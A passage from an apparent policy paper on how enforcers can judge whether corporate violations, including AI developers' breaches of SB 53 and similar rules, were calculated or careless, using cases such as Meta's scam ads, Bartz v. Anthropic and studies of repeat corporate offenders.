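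A December 2025 Reuters story describes the same kind of comparison with a different result. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers' identities would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do so only if lawmakers required it. Taiwan required it and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulators and called verification "not a silver bullet".

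Whether this was a priced-in violation also depends on whether Meta broke the law, which is still undecided. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, citing the leaked documents and alleging false advertising and unfair business practices (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected this (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The Commission has yet to make a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was above $200 billion, so the maximum fine is more than $12 billion, or twelve times the largest penalty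 the document anticipated.

Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that a jury had found the company liable for violating consumer protection laws. Meta had argued for a penalty between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*, while the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta plans to appeal, as Katz (2026) reported in *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case*. An enforcer judging whether a company calculated that a violation would pay should use the figures the company had at the time, because a violation that led to a huge penalty may have looked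 cheap when the company chose it.

### Why profit does not prove intent

Even if nobody at Company A weighed the gain against the penalty, and the launch staff simply assumed the test had happened, the company would still launch eight weeks early, gain $150 million and face an expected penalty of $0.25 million under SB 53. The calculation would be the same if executives had planned the violation. It can therefore show that Company A had a motive, but not that anyone acted on it.

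The fact that a violation paid is only weak evidence that it was calculated, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 200 tests were skipped, 60 by calculation and 140 through carelessness. Skipping a test nearly always saves time, and penalties are rare, so suppose also that 57 of the calculated violations and 119 of the careless ones paid. An enforcer who didn't know whether a given violation paid would put the chance that it was calculated at 30%. Learning that it paid should raise this only to 32% (57 out of 176). A loss is more informative. Only 24 of the violations lost money, and three of those were calculated, so learning of a loss should lower the chance to about 13%. The real proportions are unknown, but the pattern should hold wherever careless violations usually pay.

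Companies can also drift into profitable violations without planning them or making a simple mistake. Langevoort's essay in The Regulatory Review describes how lax enforcement rewards overconfidence. People who take risks gain status and power, then encourage others to take more. They may sincerely consider themselves law-abiding. An enforcer investigating such a company would find large gains and no memo comparing them with a fine. Langevoort offers this as a psychological explanation, and says he only suspects that promotions at banks before the financial crisis would support it.

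Even Meta's documents are mixed evidence. A 2022 document blamed weak automated scam detection on a "lack of investment". In 2023, safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages. Without the November 2024 comparison, an enforcer could read these as signs of a company failing to keep up, though ignoring the reports presumably saved money as well.

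Estimating the gain still helps when the cause is unclear. A gap as wide as Company A's, $150 million against $0.25 million, is a good reason to demand the records of the launch decision. The enforcer can also use the estimate as the minimum penalty, whatever those records contain. The EPA seeks to recover the benefit from careless violators as well as deliberate ones, because both have an advantage over competitors that paid to comply.

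## Reading the evidence of what the company knew and could do

To find out whether anyone acted on a motive like Company A's, an enforcer needs evidence of what people at the company knew before the violation and whether the company could comply. Nearly all such evidence also fits an innocent explanation. The table gives both readings for Company A's skipped test, and the facts that would help tell them apart.

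| Evidence | If the company calculated | If it was incompetent | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer or employee warned of the problem before launch | Executives read the warning and launched anyway | The warning stopped with a manager who had no time or authority to act | Whether anyone who could delay the launch read it and replied |
| Someone estimated the penalty | Executives wanted the figure to decide whether to run the test | Finance staff estimate all legal risks as a routine | The date of the estimate, and whether it appears in the launch papers beside the gain |
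| Someone approved the launch | A senior executive knowingly waived the test | Managers signed a form that did not mention the test | What the approver had read |
| The regulator received a false or incomplete account | Staff hid the missing test | Staff repeated a mistake they believed, or had lost the records | Whether the people who wrote the account knew the truth |
| The company dropped the test close to launch | The test threatened the launch date | The date moved and nobody told the testing team | Whether the company also missed tests that would have delayed nothing |
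| The testing team was small | Executives refused to enlarge it, knowing that tests would lapse | Nobody noticed that the work had outgrown the team | Requests for staff, and the reasons for refusing them |
| Similar rivals ran the test | Company A could have run it too | Rivals had built a skill that Company A still lacked | Whether Company A had run the test before |
| The regulator gave notice of the breach | The company stalls, and repairs only what the regulator found | It admits the fault, then misses its own deadlines | Whether it stops the profitable conduct in the meantime |

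Looking at tests that would not have delayed a launch is useful because a badly organized company should sometimes make mistakes that hurt it, such as running a test twice or holding back a model that needed no test. If every mistake at Company A brought a launch forward, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, since careless people under pressure to launch tend to forget the things that slow them down.

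The table leaves out good-faith disagreement, which some of the same evidence supports. For example, a lawyer's memo about the rule may have advised that it did not apply. Langevoort's essay in The Regulatory Review describes people at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, who regarded accounting standards as archaic and felt free to get around them. Such a belief can be sincere even when it suits the business, so it helps to know whether the company objected openly to the rule before breaking it.

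Langevoort (2016), in *Cultures of Compliance*, distinguishes the legal risk a firm faces from the risk its managers believe it faces. Whether managers weighed the penalty against the gain depends on what they believed. If Company A's executives believed the expected penalty was $50 million when it was $0.25 million, and launched anyway for a gain of $150 million, they still weighed the two. Few companies write down such a comparison as plainly as in Meta's document on scam advertising, so the lack of a written comparison is only weak evidence of innocence.

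Evidence about who approved a decision can also show whose interests it served. Langevoort points out that managers often break the law for their own benefit rather than the firm's. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may correctly expect to leave before the company is fined. The company then looks reckless with its money, although the manager acted carefully in his own financial interest.

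The size of a compliance program is poor evidence of what a firm could do. According to Langevoort, all major firms now do something in the name of compliance, and successful firms are usually good at managing impressions. He mentions Intel, whose antitrust program won praise in 2001, shortly before the company got into serious antitrust trouble. Company A might have a large safety department with no power to stop a launch. Enforcers can check whether the department has ever delayed one.

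### Why Anthropic downloaded pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* provides an unusually full set of documents to practice on. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. This account comes from the *Order on Fair Use* that Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on June 23, 2025. Anthropic had asked him to rule before trial that its copying was fair use, a defense to copyright infringement. Judges resolve factual doubts against the side that makes such a request, so Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated books, and his description is not a finding after a trial.

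By that account, Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to take them, to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021 a cofounder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis that he also knew were pirated. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library.

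This makes incompetence an unlikely explanation. A founder downloaded the books himself and knew where they came from, and the chief executive's phrase gives a reason for not buying them. According to the order, another major technology company reached a licensing agreement with a major publisher in 2024, so a firm in a similar position had lawful options, although this was about three years after the first downloads.

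It is harder to dismiss the possibility that Anthropic disagreed about the law in good faith. The company argued that it needed the copies to train its models, and Judge Alsup agreed that the training itself was fair use, so in his view it was right about a large part of the law. But he held that keeping pirated books in a permanent general library was a separate use, which the training did not excuse. Anthropic's own lawyer had told him that a research purpose does not entitle anyone to "take any textbook you want".

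Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence. As it trained more models, it became "not so gung ho about" using pirated books "for legal reasons", yet it kept the files. Those doubts can't show what Mann or Amodei thought in 2021, but they help show what the company knew while it kept the copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books with as little of the "slog" as possible. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on printed books and scanned them, which Alsup held to be fair use. A firm that meant to correct an error would probably also have deleted the pirated files.

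For the purpose of its request, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith and argued that this made no difference. Alsup did not base his decision on bad faith, but wrote that it would matter to whether the infringement was willful, which affects the damages. He left both willfulness and damages for trial. He described no estimate by anyone at Anthropic of what the piracy might cost, so the order supports a finding of calculated noncompliance but not of a priced-in violation.

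The trial never decided the matter because Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including fear of a larger award, so the payment does not establish willfulness either.

Evidence of approval has also come up in a similar lawsuit against Meta. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* describes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as giving his "sign-off" to the company's use of pirate libraries. The Guild represents writers, and this is its reading of the case, not a court's finding. If it's correct, the downloads can't be blamed on a careless engineer, but an enforcer would still need to know what Zuckerberg's advisers had told him about the law.

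### What silence can mean

Often an enforcer has no internal documents and can see only that something the law requires is missing. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a missing item can prove. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post the results and notify applicants.

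For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Two employers with identical software can reach different answers because one gives the software's score more weight. So an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". The researchers could count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law.

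The researchers list seven explanations for a missing document, covering compliance and all the causes of noncompliance. The employer may have complied, because it uses no such tool or sent its notices by email. Three explanations look like incompetence: it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where nobody can find it. It may also have decided, in good faith or otherwise, that the law does not cover its tool. Finally, it may have received the audit and withheld it to reduce its legal risk, which is calculation.

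When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some other employers seem to have weighed the risks of complying. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The audits that were posted also had suspiciously good results. Only nine of their 386 comparisons between groups fell below 0.8, the ratio under which federal agencies usually suspect discrimination. An employer with a bad result had reason to hide it, because a discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum fine for not posting an audit, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year. But this evidence concerns employers in general and would not justify accusing any particular one.

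*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, more than an earlier search had found, but estimated that they covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. An enforcer who suspects a violation should therefore archive the company's public pages before making contact.

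A regulator's silence does not mean that a company has complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

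Model developers can have lawful reasons for silence too. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, but it partly exempts free open-source models that pose no systemic risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains that these need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Silence is better evidence when the company has less say over whether the law covers it. SB 53, for example, defines large developers by computing power and revenue, so Company A could hardly claim it thought the law didn't apply to it.

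### What developers publish about their own promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023 and 2024. The scores came from 30 yes-or-no questions, answered using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

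A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and a careful company might well keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the 16 build few models of their own and so have few weights to guard. The scores are therefore weak evidence that any company broke a promise, and breaking one carried no legal penalty.

Such scores are more useful for comparing rivals. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, scored at least 60%. If five of them documented a safety step and the sixth did not, the sixth could hardly say that it was impossible. But an enforcer should first check that the rivals really did what they reported. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, and concludes that outsiders can hardly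 verify that a description is complete unless they already know which data to look for. As a precedent, it cites a 1994 sample of American food labels, in which regulators found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

Changes to safety frameworks are a different kind of evidence, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks, and compared eight of the revisions with the developers' own accounts of them. The accounts did not describe 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction. On a looser test, which gave credit for mentioning the general subject, 30% were still missing.

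An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, and gave doubling as the example. The new version dropped the example, which made the threshold vaguer, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader of the announcement would probably have expected a more exact threshold.

Zhu considers two explanations, which resemble the two readings in the table. In a large organization, the people who write the announcement may not know about every change, in which case favorable and unfavorable changes should go missing about equally often. Alternatively, organizations may present themselves favorably to outsiders, in which case unfavorable changes should go missing more often. Unfavorable changes did go missing more often. Accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared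 with 52% of those that strengthened one.

This is the same reasoning as looking for mistakes that hurt the company. The gap suggests that disorganization is not the whole explanation, but Zhu declines to infer intent, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about what is new. The gap is also modest, and a single unannounced weakening is little evidence of its cause. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Failing to announce a weakening usually isn't a violation either, because SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, not to list every altered commitment.

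### Combining the evidence

An enforcer can weigh several items of evidence together using likelihood ratios. The ratio for an item is the probability of finding it if the violation was calculated, divided by the probability of finding it if the violation had another cause. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the violation was calculated, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it was not.

Suppose the enforcer starts with a 30% chance that Company A's violation was calculated, which gives odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The enforcer then finds a legal memo naming the risk, and learns that nobody at Company A was responsible for the test and that the company never told the regulator the test was missing. To update the odds, the enforcer multiplies them by the ratio for each finding. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

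| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Legal memo naming the risk | 6 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Nobody responsible for the test | 0.5 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Silence toward the regulator | 3 | 3.86 | 79% |

Without the memo, the odds are 0.43 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.64, and the probability is 39%. An American civil court usually requires proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so on these numbers the enforcer could prove the violation was calculated with the memo but not without it. Neither probability is nearly high enough for a criminal conviction.

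These ratios are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often calculating and careless AI developers write such memos, and an enforcer who chose 3 for the memo instead of 6 would finish at 66%. The method is still useful because it makes the enforcer ask how often the same evidence would turn up at a careless company. Silence has a fairly low ratio because a company that doesn't know it skipped a test won't report it either.

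The enforcer can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent given the cause, meaning that among calculating companies, and separately among the rest, finding one item does not change the chance of finding another. The memo and the silence could easily be dependent, because a lawyer who names a risk in writing may also advise the company not to volunteer information. If the silence deserves a ratio of only 1.5 once the enforcer has seen the memo, the final probability falls from 79% to 66%. For the same reason, three emails repeating one lawyer's warning should count as little more than one email.

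"Another cause" covers both incompetence and good-faith disagreement, and a memo can affect their chances differently. Suppose the starting chances are 30% for calculation, 50% for incompetence and 20% for good-faith disagreement, and that such a memo exists in 60%, 2% and 30% of those cases respectively. The memo's ratio is still 6. After finding it, the enforcer should put calculation at 72%, good-faith disagreement at 24% and incompetence at 4%. The memo has almost ruled out incompetence but slightly raised the chance of good-faith disagreement, so the enforcer should next look at what the lawyer thought the rule meant.

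### How enforcers get the evidence, and what privilege hides

The company itself holds much of the evidence in the table. Before filing a suit, California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. The European Commission can also demand information under the AI Act. However, *Null Compliance* notes that Local Law 144 relies on complaints and gives the city department no power to look for evidence, which helps explain why silence there was so hard to interpret.

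In private lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and the emails in *Bartz* became public that way. Anthropic resisted some of this disclosure. It produced a spreadsheet showing which data it had used to train various models, then withdrew it, and the dispute was still open when Judge Alsup ruled. Anthropic had the burden of proving fair use, so he held the gaps in the record against it. When a company has the burden of proof, incomplete records hurt its case, whatever the reason for the gaps. An enforcer who has to prove intent usually lacks that advantage.

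Reports that a company files before any dispute are valuable because they record what it knew on a given date. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for private periodic reports. They propose that these reports cover the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that developers run internally. If Company A had reported in March that its biological-weapons test was on schedule, then launched in April without running it, the enforcer could ask what had changed. A false report is also evidence of concealment. The robotaxi company Cruise admitted in 2024 to giving federal regulators a false report about a crash.

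Whistleblowers can supply evidence that company reports leave out, such as who said what in a launch meeting. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an employee sees only part of a company and may choose the most damaging documents, so the enforcer should ask for the surrounding files before concluding that nobody replied to a warning.

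Audits are better at showing what a company could do than what its executives knew. Only an auditor with enough access can establish that Company A had the staff and equipment for the test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules left the auditor to decide how to examine a hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who is hired by the company and sees only what it provides may miss what the company missed.

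The legal memo in the example is the item most likely to stay hidden. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their bias audits, to find and fix gaps before they become liabilities. Such a review could help an honest company, but if a company reads it and fixes nothing, the enforcer may be unable to obtain the clearest proof that the company knew. American courts generally do not let anyone infer guilt from a claim of privilege, so the enforcer would be left with 39% instead of 79%.

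Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Company A can withhold its lawyer's memo, but its staff must still answer questions about whether they ran the test and when they told the launch team. Privilege also does not protect advice that a client sought in order to commit a crime or fraud. A company that cites its lawyers' advice as a defense normally has to disclose that advice, so Company A would normally have to choose between withholding the advice and claiming that its lawyers had honestly read the promise as not covering a small revision. Privilege is narrower in some European proceedings, and the Court of Justice has held that in competition cases it does not extend to a company's in-house lawyers. If the Commission can apply the same rule under the AI Act, it may be able to read an in-house lawyer's memo that California's Attorney General cannot.

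## What a record of repeated violations shows

Even with little access to a company's internal documents, such as its lawyer's memos, an enforcer can check its past fines and judgments, which the company can't withhold. Recidivism, or violating again after an earlier violation or sanction, can look like calculated noncompliance, because a firm that pays one fine after another seems to have decided that the fines are worth paying. But a badly organized firm may also repeat its mistakes.

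### Studies of repeat offenders

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of corporate offending, each covering at least five years. In the best known, published in 1949, the criminologist Edwin Sutherland traced criminal, civil and regulatory decisions against 70 of the largest American manufacturing, mining and mercantile companies over an average of 45 years. Most of these companies had at least one violation, and some had enough to count as chronic offenders. A big company does so much in 45 years that a clean record would be surprising, so it is more useful to know how unevenly violations are spread among companies.

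In an early study, published in 1980, the sociologists Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager collected the actions that 24 federal agencies brought against 582 of the largest American corporations in 1975 and 1976. About 60% of the companies faced at least one action. Of the 477 manufacturers, 38 faced ten or more and had about half of all the manufacturers' violations. Clinard and Yeager estimated that they had missed a quarter to a third of the government's actions. Their study covered too few years to be included in Kluin and colleagues' review, but studies in that review have found similar concentrations. The table compares Clinard and Yeager's result with three of these: Kluin and co-authors' study of Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals, Hunter's study of environmental offenses in the United Kingdom, and Sally Simpson and colleagues' study of large American companies.

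| Companies | Period | How the violations were spread |
|---|---|---|
| 477 large American manufacturers | 1975–1976 | 8% of companies had 52% of violations |
| 567 Dutch chemical companies | 2007–2021 | 11% had 34% |
| 2,952 companies in the United Kingdom | 2000–2016 | 18% had 50% |
| 3,385 large American companies | 1996–2013 | 3% offended often, 12% occasionally, and 85% never or almost never |

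Some of these counts include accusations that nobody had proved. Simpson and colleagues counted alleged incidents, for instance, while Hunter counted only concluded cases.

An offender's rate of violations can change over time. In Simpson and colleagues' study, the small group of frequent offenders offended less often as the years passed. Among the Dutch companies, one group fell from about 9.5 violations a year to 3, while another rose from 1 to 5.5. An enforcer should therefore give recent years more weight and look at whether the number is rising or falling.

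It also matters whether an enforcer compares a company with other companies or with its own past. Several of the reviewed studies found that past violations predict future ones. But Simpson and Schell, who studied workplace-safety violations at 55 paper, oil and steel companies, found this only when they compared companies with one another. When they followed the same companies over time, violations fell in later years. A company can have more violations than its competitors and still have fewer than it used to.

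Simpson and Christopher Koper studied 38 corporations that had faced at least one charge of a serious antitrust violation between 1928 and 1981, and estimated whether being penalized made a company less likely to offend again. Companies seemed to reoffend less after guilty verdicts, and after Congress turned the offense from a misdemeanor into a felony, but these results were not robust. The company's industry had a much stronger effect. This suggests comparing a repeat offender with its direct competitors before deciding that the problem is specific to that company. In a later study, Simpson and Koper found that offending fell after a change of chief executive. Some repeat offending may therefore come from the people in charge, but the finding doesn't show whether it was deliberate, because a new chief executive might either stop a deliberate practice or repair a disorganized department.

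*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report from the advocacy group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2019), examined 535 agreements that had let companies avoid prosecution by the US Justice Department since 1992. Some were deferred prosecution agreements, and the rest were non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors usually file no charges. Claypool found 38 companies that had signed an agreement and later faced another federal criminal enforcement action. Prosecutors did not necessarily take all 38 to court. Of the 38, 25 pleaded guilty to later crimes and 24 received at least one further agreement, so some did both.

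The 38 companies account for 78 of the 535 agreements. If each of the other 457 agreements was with a different company, about 8% of the roughly 495 companies faced a second action. This rough estimate may understate the eventual rate, because companies that signed in 2018 had hardly had time to offend again. Claypool concludes that the agreements fail to prevent repeat offending, but showing this would require comparing these companies with similar ones that prosecutors convicted instead.

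The count also depends on what recidivism means. Werden and Hammond, two officials in the Justice Department's antitrust division, point out that in ordinary usage the word means relapsing into crime. A company relapses only if it offends after the authorities have dealt with an earlier offense, but years can pass between a crime and the enforcement action. The medical device maker Stryker is among Claypool's 38. It signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2005 over alleged antitrust violations that it had been the first company to report. It signed another in 2014 over fraud to which its subsidiary OtisMed pleaded guilty, but Stryker did not own OtisMed when the fraud took place. Stryker did not admit responsibility in either agreement, and it would be hard to call the second a relapse.

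### One kind of violation or many

Kluin and colleagues suggest considering which rules a company has broken as well as how often it has broken them. If it keeps breaking one kind of rule, the cause is probably specific to that rule, such as missing expertise, and the enforcer's response should be specific too. If it breaks many different rules, the cause is more likely to be its culture or structure, such as weak internal controls or rewards for people who cut corners.

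Suppose Company A skipped four biological-weapons tests in three years but met its other obligations. It may have nobody who knows how to run those tests, and an enforcer could order it to hire specialists. Now suppose it skipped only one test but also filed two incident reports late, published a false statement about its safeguards, and punished an employee who complained. Hiring specialists would fix little of this, so the enforcer should look for a common cause, such as a chief executive who overrules anyone who causes a delay.

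This diagnostic is sensible but untested. Most studies in the review covered only one or two kinds of offense. Of those that covered more, only Baucus and Near's analyzed each kind separately. It followed 182 Fortune 500 companies from 1974 to 1983 and found that mostly the same factors predicted every kind of offense, with some exceptions for antitrust. This is limited evidence that companies commit various kinds of offenses instead of specializing in one.

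Meester and colleagues later scored how varied the violations by Clinard and Yeager's companies were, using 1,415 violations of six types of law across 14 industries. A low score means that violations were concentrated in a few types of law, and a score near 1 means that they were spread widely. Oil refining and metal manufacturing had the lowest scores, both 0.42, and metal products had the highest, 0.95. Offending was varied in most industries. If the scores pool all the companies in an industry, though, they don't show that any one company broke many types of law, because an industry could score high even if each company broke only one type.

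Breaking the same rule repeatedly doesn't by itself show that a company is calculating, and neither does breaking many different rules. A calculating company would be expected to repeat whichever violation is profitable. If Company A profits from skipping a test but gains nothing from filing a report late, it has reason to keep skipping tests and file every report on time, and its record would look like missing expertise. A calculating company might also break many different rules because the penalties for all of them are low, and its record would then look like a bad culture. That impression may be accurate, because a company where people routinely weigh rules against fines has a bad culture.

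A long record is better evidence than a single case of whether a company's mistakes always help it. Suppose half of Company A's obligations are expensive to meet and half are cheap, and all six of its violations concern expensive ones. If careless mistakes were equally likely to fall on either half, the chance that all six would concern expensive obligations is one in 64, or about 1.6%. But careless firms tend to neglect the rules that hinder their main business. If three-quarters of careless mistakes fall on expensive obligations, the chance rises to about 18%, and the pattern is much weaker evidence that the violations were calculated.

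A company's conduct between violations is probably better evidence than the number of violations. Before the first sanction, Company A could say that it didn't understand what the rule required. After the sanction, that claim is hard to believe, at least from anyone who dealt with it. If the company then hired testers and set up a procedure but still missed a test, incompetence remains likely. If it paid the fine and changed nothing, someone may have decided that the next fine would be affordable too, and the enforcer should ask for records of what managers discussed after the first. A further violation after a final court ruling is strong evidence against good-faith disagreement, because a good-faith objector normally obeys once it has lost in court.

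### Why a long record can mislead

Large companies have more opportunities to break rules. A dozen of the studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed found that larger companies were more likely to offend, but the result can depend on whether researchers count violations or calculate a rate. Simpson and colleagues studied environmental violations at 67 paper, oil and steel companies and found that those with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer for their size.

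Suppose Company A has a rival, Company B, one-tenth its size. Over several years, Company A releases 200 model versions and Company B releases 20, and each version needs a test. Enforcers find that Company A missed ten tests and Company B missed two.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that needed a test | 200 | 20 |
| Missed tests found | 10 | 2 |
| Missed tests per 100 releases | 5 | 10 |

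Company A has five times as many violations but half the violation rate. A newspaper would probably call Company A the worse offender, while an enforcer deciding which company is worse at testing should look harder at Company B. But Company B's record is so short that its higher rate could easily be luck. If its underlying rate of missed tests were 5%, the same as Company A's, it would have about a one-in-four chance of missing two or more out of 20.

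The rate also depends on what share of violations enforcers find. If they found every missed test at Company B but only a quarter of those at Company A, Company A actually missed 40 tests, or 20 per 100 releases, twice Company B's rate. Nearly all the studies in the review rely on official records, which omit violations the authorities never discovered.

Regulators also tend to look harder at companies they have already caught. Kluin and colleagues note that inspectors who find a serious violation usually return to see whether the company has fixed it, and may find more on the second visit. A company's record can then get worse while its conduct stays the same. The Dutch study of chemical companies accounted for the number of inspections, and an enforcer can do something similar by dividing violations by inspections or investigations. This corrects only part of the problem, because a regulator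 that suspects a company may also search more thoroughly on each visit.

Finally, official records often contain little evidence about fault. Many civil and regulatory cases end in settlements that don't require the company to admit anything. Criminal settlements usually establish more. The company accepted responsibility in all but seven of the Justice Department's 126 enforcement actions against Claypool's 38 companies. But a company negotiates the wording of its admission, and it can admit what its employees did without admitting that its executives knew. Only 12% of the workplace-safety violations that Simpson and Schell studied were classed as "willful", "repeat" or "unclassified". Perhaps few employers broke the rules deliberately, or perhaps inspectors seldom had the evidence to prove it.

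### How American prosecutors treat repeat offenders

Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a judge adds points to a company's culpability score for similar past misconduct. The company gets one point if it offended within ten years of a conviction for similar misconduct, or two if it offended within five. Civil or administrative findings can have the same effect if they cover at least two separate instances of similar misconduct. A company with a score of five faces a fine of one to two times the base fine. Two more points raise that to between 1.4 and 2.8 times, so with a base fine of $10 million, the range rises from $10–20 million to $14–28 million.

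A 40% increase would not deter a firm whose gain was hundreds of times the expected penalty. The extra points also require a formal finding, such as a conviction or guilty plea. A deferred prosecution agreement without a guilty plea normally adds none, even if the company admitted the facts. Claypool notes that the guidelines count a subsidiary's offenses as the parent company's, but give judges considerable discretion over separate lines of business. This matters for a company like Meta or Google, whose AI division might argue that it should not answer for the advertising business's offenses.

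Most cases against large companies never reach a judge's calculation, because prosecutors decide whether to charge the company at all. The Justice Department instructs them in its manual to consider the company's history of misconduct, but Claypool argues that they often overlooked it. In 21 of the 38 cases, the company faced another action before its agreement expired or within a year and a half afterwards, and the department did not treat the apparent breach as a breach. Claypool found only seven occasions when the department had punished a company for violating an agreement, four times by extending the agreement and three times by prosecuting.

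The cases of UBS and HSBC show the range of outcomes. In 2015 the department declared that UBS had broken a non-prosecution agreement over the manipulation of interest rates, and the bank agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud. HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over money laundering and sanctions violations. In 2016 Bloomberg reported that prosecutors were considering charges over alleged illegal currency trading, which could have revived the earlier case. The department announced no charges against HSBC while the agreement lasted, and five weeks after it expired, announced a second deferred prosecution agreement with the bank.

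The Justice Department has since revised its approach. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record of misconduct, including offenses unlike the new one. In September 2022 she added that criminal cases more than ten years old, and civil or regulatory ones more than five years old, should generally count for less, and she discouraged successive agreements with the same company. In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division narrowed the test. Under its policy, a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can expect to avoid prosecution, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Prior misconduct counts as aggravating if it was similar and led to a criminal resolution within the previous five years.

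An enforcer who wants to diagnose the cause of a company's violations should read its whole record, even where the law or policy counts only part of it. Looking only at similar misconduct makes sense for catching a company that keeps breaking the same rule after a warning. But a company that commits bribery one year, accounting fraud two years later and then an environmental crime could look like a first offender each time. By Kluin and colleagues' reasoning, that is the company most likely to have something wrong with its culture or structure.

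### AI developers' short records

These methods currently work poorly on AI developers because there are few established violations to count. SB 53 is little more than a year old and the RAISE Act has not taken effect, so no developer can have a long record under either. Meta and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI have longer histories under privacy law, but most of what people cite against the leading developers is still an allegation or a settlement.

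A short clean record is weak evidence of good conduct. Suppose an enforcer thinks a developer is equally likely to be a frequent offender, which enforcers would catch once every two years on average, or a rare one, which they would catch once every ten. The frequent offender would have about a 61% chance of a clean first year, and the rare one about a 90% chance. After one clean year, the enforcer should lower its estimate of the chance that the developer is a frequent offender from 50% to only about 40%. Five clean years would lower it to about 12%.

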